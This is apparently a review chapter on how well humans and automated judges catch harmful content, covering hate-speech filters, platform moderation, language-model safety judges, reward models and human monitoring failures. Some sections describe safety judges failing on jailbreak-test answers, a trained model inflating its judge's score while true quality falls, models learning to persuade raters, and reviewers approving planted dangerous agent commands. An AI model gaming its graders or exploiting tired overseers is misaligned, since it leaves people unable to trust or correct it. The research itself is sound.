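In 2020, hate-speech filters often flagged innocent posts that contained hateful words. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) used 29 kinds of test to look for such weaknesses, and found serious ones in academic models and two commercial filters. Some tests used counter-speech, which quotes a hateful remark in order to condemn it. Others used reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. A filter that has learned to treat a slur as a sign of hate will flag both, much as Zech's pneumonia detector could use the hospital as a clue.

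Reclaimed slurs still cause trouble. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested whether current models could tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones, and measured their success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall (the true positive rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

WildGuard, a classifier designed for chatbot safety, scored zero because it almost never recognised a reclaimed use. It labelled nearly everything derogatory, which gave it an accuracy of 37%. Other systems identified reclaimed uses reasonably well on average but still tended to treat them as hateful or toxic, so a filter could remove a post even after recognising what the speaker meant.

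Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on ordinary posts, in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They sampled 540,000 tweets in eight languages from one day in September 2022 and had three trained native speakers label each one under Twitter's rules at the time. Only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. None of the trained detectors had both high precision and high recall at any threshold. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model released long after the tweets were posted, caught a large share of the hateful tweets but with very low precision.

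Most of the trained detectors' false alarms were tweets that were rude but didn't attack a protected group. These made up 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by hate score. Such tweets are far more common on a real platform than in the usual test collections, which is one reason detectors look better in those collections. The detectors did especially badly in non-European languages. But they also did worse in English than in several other European languages, so more data doesn't guarantee success.

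The detectors were more useful for ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. At the average prevalence, someone who read all of these would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22.

Tonneau and colleagues used human labels as the standard, so they couldn't measure whether moderators would have been more accurate than the detectors. Twitter had both filters and moderators, but 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later. In a simulation, moderators read the tweets with the highest combined scores for hate and early engagement, so they couldn't catch hateful tweets ranked too low to reach them. With as many moderators as Twitter reported having, this would have prevented an average of only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate across six languages. Preventing most of the exposure would have taken about 1,000 moderators for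 German and at least ten times as many for Arabic.

### Giving a model the new rule

Majumdar and colleagues collected 4,000 Bluesky posts to see whether a model can follow a platform's rules. Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. The team then gave general-purpose models different amounts of the policy.

The models flagged far too many posts when given only the names and short definitions of the forbidden categories. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 with the full policy caught 67% of the harmful posts, and 55% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.60. Bluesky's own system flagged no harmless posts in that sample but caught only 12% of the harmful ones, for an F1 of 0.22.

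Commercial software assigns six of Bluesky's nine main labels, and human moderators assign the other three, for rudeness, intolerance and threats, so this wasn't a test of models against people. The random sample also contained only about 27 harmful posts, so the scores are rough. GPT-5.6, which had the same instructions, scored only 0.41.

Llama Guard, which Meta trained specifically to spot unsafe content, provides better evidence about rule changes. It had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, while the general-purpose model it was built from had 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full policy didn't close the gap. Training on one fixed list of harms seems to have made the model worse at following a different list.

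Majumdar and colleagues also tried showing models past decisions instead of rules. Gemini 3.5 did about as well, with an F1 of 0.59, but cost about three times as much. *Case as Judge* proposes a similar method, in which a platform updates a library of decided cases whenever its policy changes, without changing the model.

So a written rule removes much, but perhaps not all, of the advantage that people have over a trained filter when the policy changes. Within each model, 95% to 96% of verdicts stayed the same however much of the policy it received, so most posts were easy to classify or the models already had similar standards. The experiment did not test rules that contradicted a model's usual judgment, such as permission for insults it would normally flag. That would be a harder test, and the results on reclaimed slurs give reason to expect some failures.

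A new rule also doesn't give a model the meaning of a new word. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that language models reflect how people used language in the past, while moderation depends on how a community uses it now. A platform can reduce this problem by adding recent examples to the instructions, but somebody has to notice the new usage first. A moderator who belongs to the community or follows the news is well placed to do so.

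### Professional reviewers against general-purpose models

Zefr, a company that advertisers pay to keep their advertisements away from unsuitable videos, compared its professional reviewers with six models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The reviewers and models had to recognise drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and content for children, which some advertisers must avoid. About 55% of the videos belonged to the category they were tested for.

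| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for all videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash caught slightly more of the risky videos than the reviewers did, but it scored lower because of false alarms. By the study's figures, it flagged about 23% of the safe videos, while the reviewers flagged about 2%. GPT-4o made the opposite error, missing 36% of the videos showing death, injury or war.

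Some mistakes show that the models relied on individual words. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a video about a lawn-care business called a "grass dealer". The models generally did worse in languages other than English. All six correctly put a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, in the death and injury category, which the reviewer had not done.

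The human score is probably too high. The labels were the reviewers' own verdicts, except where a senior colleague checked a sample and corrected errors. The human score therefore measures how often the colleague overruled the reviewers, while the models had to match labels that were mostly the reviewers' own. Zefr also sells brand-safety services that combine people and software. The models are now old, so the accuracy gap may have closed. Even then, human review cost 65 cents per video, compared with 2 cents for Flash-Lite.

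### What happened when moderators went home

In March 2020, the pandemic forced large platforms to send moderators home and rely more on software. This came close to an experiment on what human moderators add, though the platforms made other changes at the same time.

YouTube normally has people check many of the videos its software flags, and each quarter they clear millions of them. With fewer people available during Covid-19, it could either remove fewer videos or let the software remove them without a check. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that it chose the second and knowingly accepted more wrongful removals, especially for violent extremism and child safety. Removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

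TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and the share that succeeded doubled from 25% to 50%. YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as before.

The appeals do not establish that half of the software's removals were mistakes, because fewer than 3% of removals were appealed and people who have broken the rules have less reason to appeal. The number of mistakes would be 161,000 if every wrongly removed video had been restored on appeal, and 5.7 million if the other removals had been wrong as often as the appealed ones. YouTube also changed how it counted appeals that June, which makes the two quarters harder to compare.

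YouTube had deliberately made the software stricter, so even a reliable error count wouldn't show how good it was at its normal setting. The episode does show that the human checks had been preventing many false alarms, but it gives no information about the harmful videos that both people and software missed.

Facebook had the opposite problem in some categories. Rosen (2020) acknowledged in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that with fewer reviewers the company had acted on less content about suicide and self-injury on Facebook and Instagram, and on less child sexual exploitation on Instagram. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* reports that actions against suicide and self-injury content on Facebook fell from 1.7 million in the first quarter to 911,000 in the second.

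Rosen, then a Facebook vice president, explained that people review this material and also help improve the software that finds identical or nearly identical copies. Losing a reviewer could therefore mean losing many automatic removals as well. Instagram's numbers recovered in the third quarter, as reviewers returned. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) shows that they rose from 277,400 to 1.3 million for suicide and self-injury, and from 481,000 to 1.0 million for child nudity and sexual exploitation.

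The timing on Facebook itself fits this explanation less well. Actions against suicide and self-injury content fell from 5 million at the end of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, but the reviewers only went home in March. Either some of the decline had another cause, or actions dropped extraordinarily sharply in the last weeks of March. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* lists revisions to the figures for this category.

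The number of removals depends on how much harmful content users post, which may well have changed during lockdown. Facebook had stopped calculating the prevalence of some kinds of harmful content and couldn't always offer appeals, so the usual checks on these numbers were missing. Its removals of hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million. Rosen attributed the increase to better and more widely used software in several languages, not to the absence of moderators.

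### Platforms replace moderators with AI

Meta's current cuts to human moderation are meant to last. In March 2026, the company announced that it would rely less on outside moderation companies and use more advanced AI systems. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report, language models have taken over about half of the moderation requests that people used to handle. Meta plans to raise this share to more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

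TikTok is also cutting moderators in favour of AI (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). Layoffs at TikTok and Meta have affected hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain, but the companies are moving some of the work elsewhere (Israel, 2026, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*), so AI isn't replacing all of these people.

Meta (2026) reports that in early tests its automated systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The systems also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The Decoder reports that, by Meta's figures, the systems made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations across Meta's content policies.

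These are the most favourable results for AI in moderation, and they come from a setting where people might be expected to do better. Meta even lists drug sales and scams, where offenders constantly change tactics, as work better suited to machines. Its example of an account takeover suggests why. A takeover can consist of a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which looks harmless to a reviewer. Software that connects these events has an advantage that has little to do with understanding language.

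But Meta hasn't said how many posts it tested, how it decided which verdicts were right or how results varied by language. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says only that it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers before using it. Employees quoted in the *Financial Times* report say that the models still remove or hide harmless posts. People will continue to make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

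The models also learned partly from reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. A platform that keeps too few reviewers may have few new decisions to train its models on when slang changes, and few people to notice that the models have fallen behind.

### The case against human moderators

Human moderators often disagree about borderline posts. Tonneau's trained annotators agreed only moderately on where hate speech begins, but more on extreme cases. Majumdar's two annotators agreed much more closely, but they were colleagues working from a short policy.

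Cultural knowledge doesn't transfer easily either. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extended the earlier tests to ten languages, left out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages had no direct equivalents. A moderator who has never heard a slur used in a friendly way could easily make the same mistake as WildGuard.

People are also slow. Users posted 375 million public tweets on the day that Tonneau and colleagues studied. At ten seconds per tweet, reading them all would take about 130,000 people eight hours. Tonneau and colleagues argue that people don't need to read everything. If software chose what they read, preventing 80% of the exposure to hate in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

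Moderation can also harm the people who do it. Levi and colleagues describe the damage to reviewers' well-being as documented, citing a 2023 study of moderation's psychological effects by Ruth Spence and others. That harm is a reason to prefer software for some material even where people are more accurate. Meta intends to give its AI systems the repetitive review of graphic content, which would spare moderators some of the worst material.

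## How reliable are language-model judges when checked against human ratings?

Developers use language models to check both people's posts and other models' answers. In a large 2026 study, safety judges did little better than chance on answers from adversarial tests, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. But the study covered only answers that another judge had already flagged. On broader samples, newer models agree with people much more often, though different models tend to miss the same harmful answers. In a small test on mathematics problems with known answers, students and small models were about equally good at spotting mistakes.

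### How a model grades an answer

To use a general-purpose model as a judge, a developer gives it a question, another model's answer and instructions such as a rating scale, and asks for a verdict. The developer can also get a score without having the judge write anything. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, calculated scores from the probability a model gave to each digit from 1 to 5. If 4 has a probability of 0.7 and 5 has 0.3, the score is 4.3. Safety classifiers and reward models are detectors trained to do similar work. A safety classifier labels a prompt or an answer as safe or harmful, and a reward model scores answers so that developers can train another model to produce better ones.

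Researchers usually validate a judge by having people rate a sample of answers and counting how often the judge agrees with them. Many report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement in the same way as the error consistency scores for image networks. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all the answers are faithful. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 answers (97%) from recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. But it had labelled every answer faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones, and its true positive rate and kappa were both zero.

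Even a judge with a high kappa on ordinary answers may fail in adversarial testing. Under ordinary conditions, a model tends to either clearly refuse a harmful request or comply with it. Adversarial tests also produce garbled text and answers that seem to engage with the request but contain no harmful information.

### The "coin flip" study

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines three kinds of distribution shift in these tests: the testing method can distort the answers, each model has its own style, and some subjects are harder to judge than others. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

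The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, using five testing methods. People rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted answers rated 3 or more as harmful, then compared the human ratings with the verdicts of four safety judges. They used 2,746 answers for the main comparison, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

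One judge was right about only 45% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to direct requests, and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. On Llama's answers, another judge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the testing method.

Agreement among the judges didn't show that they were right, because for several kinds of request they were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. When three judges all misclassified an answer, the fourth judge's accuracy fell to as low as 17%. It would have stayed above 50% if their errors had been unrelated.

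These errors also distorted comparisons between testing methods. Testers usually count a method as successful on a request if the judge flags at least one answer. One of the five methods can collect up to 10,000 answers per request. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance that it flags at least one of 100 harmless answers is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

To correct for false positives, the researchers multiplied each method's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of that method's flagged answers that were really harmful. A reported success rate of 90% with a precision of 30% would become 27%. In one comparison, the method that collects the most answers dropped from first place to last. The correction is rough because a request with several flagged answers is more likely to have at least one that is really harmful. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several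 flagged answers before declaring success.

### What the headline leaves out

People didn't rate a random sample of answers. The researchers first ran a separate judge, StrongREJECT, and kept only the answers it flagged, because most attempts end in an obvious refusal and rating those would have used up the budget. People rated 1,437 of the flagged answers as harmful, which is 22%. (The study prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

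This left out the easy refusals and filled the sample with harmless answers that one judge had already got wrong. If 9,500 of 10,000 answers are obvious refusals that a judge always classifies correctly, and it is right about 55% of the other 500, its accuracy is about 98% overall and 55% on the difficult answers. The "coin flip" describes only its accuracy on the difficult answers, which still matters for success rates because they are based on flagged answers. But nobody rated the answers that StrongREJECT passed, so the study can't be used to estimate how many harmful answers go undetected in total.

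The four judges were also older, specialised models, one of them built on Llama 2 from 2023. Some of their errors may have come from a different definition of "harmful". Raters had to mark an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't have worked. A judge trained to look for usable instructions could reasonably disagree.

This comparison could not show language models rating better than people, because the human ratings were the standard. The researchers reviewed 90 of the ratings they had bought from outside workers and agreed with 95% of them. This shows that people applied the scale consistently, but not how well they would have matched an independent standard.

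### Newer judges on safety questions

Judges have done much better on samples that include answers a judge had passed. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two researchers rated 200 answers without seeing any automated verdicts. GPT-4o-mini had flagged half of the answers and passed the rest. Its verdicts matched the human ratings on 93% of the 200 answers, compared with 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 82% for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.

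A judge can agree with people on 93% of a sample and still miss many harmful answers. Of the 100 answers that GPT-4o-mini had passed, 13 were harmful, while only 1 of the 100 it had flagged was harmless. If it normally flagged 10 of every 100 answers, with the same error rates, it would catch about 10 harmful answers and miss about 12. According to *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests, agreement on a sample chosen by the judge's own labels doesn't represent agreement on all answers. Its judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (kappas of 0.61 and 0.56, respectively).

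Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of several hundred pairs. The three averaged 92% on RewardBench, a general test, but only 71% on a safety collection labelled by people. Their errors overlapped heavily, although the models come from different companies. The researchers estimated how many independent judges a group is worth from its size n and the average correlation ρ between its members' errors:

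effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

On the safety pairs, the correlation between the judges' errors (ρ) was 0.60, so the three judges provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average single judge. Wrong labels may explain part of this correlation, since each one makes every judge that chose the better answer look mistaken.

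Shared errors are also a problem for deferral, in which a judge sends its uncertain verdicts to a stronger model. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested deferral with Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm. Of 267 harmful answers in a human-labelled collection, Jev judged 30 safe with at least 93% confidence, so they would never have reached the stronger model. Llama Guard 3, set to refer the same share of answers, confidently missed 15 of the same 30. If the two judges' errors were unrelated, they would have shared about three misses. Raising Jev's threshold to 99% reduced its confident misses from 11.2% of the harmful answers to 1.9%, but Jev then referred 63% of all answers.

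Two people also rated 200 answers from models in training and found 10 harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed. None of the language-model judges the researchers tried on these answers, including leading models, caught more than one of the 10. Many models may share a blind spot, or the two raters may have had a stricter idea of harm. It is hard to tell which when human ratings are the only standard.

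One way to avoid this problem is to plant errors. *HandsOnAid* (2026), a test of first-aid assistants, put one dangerous instruction into each of six answers. Four leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, caught all six. But planted errors are probably easier to spot than natural ones. On real answers, any two of the models gave exactly the same score only 53% to 64% of the time.

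### Which people set the standard?

A judge can look good or useless depending on who the human raters are. Narayanan used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five online workers had rated separately. The scores of one judge, a Qwen2.5 model, correlated on average at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the workers'.

Each worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four workers' ratings, so the workers weren't answering at random. But the experts' ratings predicted the workers' ratings no better than the judge's ratings did. The workers' ratings depended partly on which article was being summarized, but hardly at all on which system wrote the summary. Using a larger judge increased agreement with the experts but not with the workers. The experts had seen one another's scores before their final round, so the two groups differed in procedure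 as well as skill. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found a similar gap with newer judges on three of the four qualities rated.

Emotional support is another area where ordinary raters are a poor standard for testing model judges. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), lay people barely agreed with one another about chatbots' replies, while two model judges agreed well with clinically trained experts (kappas from 0.63 to 0.72).

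Models can still disagree with experts. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had 149 American physicians compare answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs. They mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but not on the order of the others. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking as the physicians' and −1 means the reverse, Gemini averaged 0.47, Claude 0.27 and GPT-5.5 −0.20. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much more highly than the physicians did.

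The physicians weren't a perfect standard either. Two physicians comparing the same pair of answers agreed only about three-quarters of the time. Physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. With only four systems, two of them nearly tied on accuracy, small differences can change the ranking a lot. OpenEvidence, whose tool ranked first, also ran the survey.

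### Answers that can be checked

In mathematics, judges can be checked against a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates and three small models whether answers to 40 competition-style problems were correct. The judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with the answering model's explanation.

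| Share of verdicts that were right | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 84% | 81% |
| Models, answering at once | 55% | 85% |
| Models, after brief reasoning | 85% | 91% |

The 55% figure largely reflects the researchers' choice of problems on which the models' immediate verdicts were right about half the time. Even on these unfavourable problems, the models did as well as the students after brief reasoning. The students had passed a placement test, so they were better at mathematics than many people, but the models were small ones from 2025.

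In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) used the proof-checking program Lean to verify most of their 250 pairs of correct and incorrect proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the correct proof a higher score in 70% of pairs. No model trained specifically as a judge did so in more than 53%, and most models trained to write proofs did even worse. These results suggest that learning to produce correct work doesn't automatically teach a model to recognise mistakes. The study had no human participants. Its models date from 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's best judges.

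Specialised judges did poorly on other objective tests too. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a small trained judge on JudgeBench, where external checks decide which of two answers is right. The judge scored 47.5%, no better than guessing. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), two small open-weight models couldn't reliably tell right answers about solar cells from wrong ones unless the researchers gave them the correct answer.

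However, a language-model judge can use a reference answer as a shortcut by looking for similar wording. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro relied more on how closely an answer's wording matched the reference than six medical experts did. The experts paid more attention to clinically important errors.

### Safety classifiers and reward models on new data

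Safety classifiers can fail on unfamiliar data as badly as the deepfake detectors did. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a widely used classifier of malicious prompts that had a perfect F1 score on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, but an F1 score of zero on 200 unseen examples. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B was 57 percentage points less accurate on new prompts than on published ones, possibly because its training data included the published prompts.

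*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that simple classifiers based on word counts confidently labeled 72% of unfamiliar malicious prompts as harmless, because words absent from their training data carried almost no weight. A small neural network caught 97.5% of the malicious prompts with a precision of 98.7%. But 97% of the test prompts were malicious, and these figures imply that the network also flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless ones.

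With a reward model, training itself causes the shift. People rate one set of answers, and developers fit the reward model to those ratings. They then train another model to get high scores from the reward model, which moves its answers further from the ones people rated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy a reward-model generalisation gap.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows a model judge's score diverging from a separate "gold" score that stood in for true quality. During training on medical questions, the judge's score for the trained model's answers to unfamiliar medical questions rose to 72%, while the gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell. Human raters can be misled in a similar way when models learn to persuade them. Scorers that write out their reasoning may be more reliable. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), one such scorer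 was compared with a scorer that output only a number, and it had less than half the squared error on mathematics harder than either had trained on.

### Judges checked on their own task

A judge is easier to trust when researchers have tested it on the same kind of answers it will grade. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for *PersistBench*, which tests whether chatbots misuse what they remember about a user. They compared several judges with human scores, chose Kimi K2 Thinking and then checked it on 102 answers. It agreed with a human rater on about 78% of pass-or-fail verdicts. On the full five-point scale, its weighted kappas were 0.63 and 0.73 for the two kinds of failure, while those between human raters averaged 0.59 and 0.56.

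A high correlation with human scores doesn't mean that a language model judges better than a person. *EuroExec* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores correlated more strongly with human scores than people's scores did with one another, partly because the model overrated the best systems and underrated the worst. Exaggerating these differences strengthened the correlation without making the individual scores more accurate.

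Although the *PersistBench* judge got about one verdict in five wrong, its ranking of eight chatbots was close to the human one, with a correlation of about 0.9. The chatbots' failure rates ranged from 4% to 91% on one part of the test, so moderate errors were unlikely to change the order much. In the "coin flip" study, the judges' errors depended on the testing method, so a method could drop from first place to last.

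*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports even closer agreement on a factual task. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human raters on 90% to 93% of answers. It also ranked four models in the same order as the raters did, even though it was one of the four.

A language-model judge that passes a check against human ratings on one kind of answer may fail on another, even within the same task. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, GPT-5.4 mini met the researchers' standard for replacing a human grader on solutions written by people but not on solutions written by models. The study had too few graders to establish this difference firmly.

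When only the judge changes, researchers can reuse answers that people have already rated. Lee and colleagues paid 14 cents to run a new version of Jev on 4,324 such answers. The new version made 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old one. If the answers change, someone has to pay for new human ratings, although a small sample may be enough to estimate the judge's error rates.

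## When do human judges fail?

Nobody can spot a fake that has no visible flaws, and novices are often confident in wrong guesses about AI text. Even experts can miss things in monitoring work that they would find in a test, because the conditions are different. In most of the experiments on deepfakes and AI-written text, about half the cases were fake or AI-written, and the judges knew to look for them. Someone who monitors an AI system may see hundreds of innocent cases for each bad one, often with an automated verdict beside them, and the system may have learned to produce output that human reviewers approve of.

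### Rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search simulated baggage images for targets. When the researchers cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this rise in misses when targets are rare the low-prevalence effect.

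Professionals can also miss more targets when targets are rare. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, describes an experiment in which newly trained airport screeners searched several sets of images. Banned objects were common in one set and rare in the others. The screeners were better at finding the objects when the objects were common, and they stayed better in the next set, where the objects were rare again.

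Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found that radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 breast specialists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The group missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one session and missed 12% of the cancers. In that session, all six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work, and at least one found each of the other eight.

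Prevalence wasn't the only difference between the session and normal work. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. Interruptions and time pressure in the clinic may still have contributed.

Signal detection theory separates two possible causes of such misses. Sensitivity is how well a searcher can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence the searcher needs before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criteria were stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. This is like raising a detector's threshold without changing its AUROC. The average is probably too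 high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. There was no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

A stricter criterion can be sensible. To make as few errors as possible, a searcher should report a target only when the evidence is more than

(1 − π) / π

times as likely to come from a bad case as from an innocent one, where π is the prevalence. The ratio is 1 when half the cases are bad and 99 when 1% are. But this treats a miss and a false alarm as equally costly, which they aren't in cancer screening. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the searcher should use the same criterion at 1% prevalence as someone who weighs the errors equally at 50%.

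The criterion may not explain all of the radiologists' misses. Their false positive rate was 27% in the session and 20% at work. If they were equally able to tell cancer from non-cancer in both settings, a drop of that size should have raised their miss rate from 12% to only about 17%, assuming the evidence follows bell curves of equal width. The false positive rates are imprecise because they come from just 50 cancer-free cases. People may also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing.

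Fleck and Mitroff (2007) give a less worrying explanation for some laboratory results. People who rarely see a target get used to pressing the "nothing here" button, and sometimes press it just before realising that they have seen one. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. This explanation fits quick keyboard tasks better than radiologists' reports.

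Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, since this feedback keeps reminding them how rare targets are. Most monitors get no such feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect on them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even shift the other way, counting milder cases as bad when clear ones become rare.

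In most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, still far more often than many monitors would see a bad case. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting objects much rarer than these.

### Long watches and approval fatigue

Loss of vigilance means that people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in traditional vigilance experiments watch for brief signals, while a screener's image stays in view until the screener moves on. Someone checking an AI agent's actions also has time to read each request, but may stop bothering to.

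Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. About half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

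Most of the commands are probably safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they review plans more closely than commands. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people.

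Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%.

The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to make the classifier the default. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier or the testers refused in this experiment, and a program that refused everything would have scored 100%. Still, the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and most people approved them even at the start of a session.

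### Accepting a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

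| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

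Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the experiment can't show how accurate the radiologists would have been alone. A detector good enough for a hospital should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. It would mislead radiologists less often, but each mistake might be harder to catch, because people who have seen a machine be right hundreds of times have less reason to check it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as preliminary evidence that can't establish how large such effects are in practice.

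*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review, describes a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without any advice. The review also reports that explanations from the AI don't reliably solve the problem, and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

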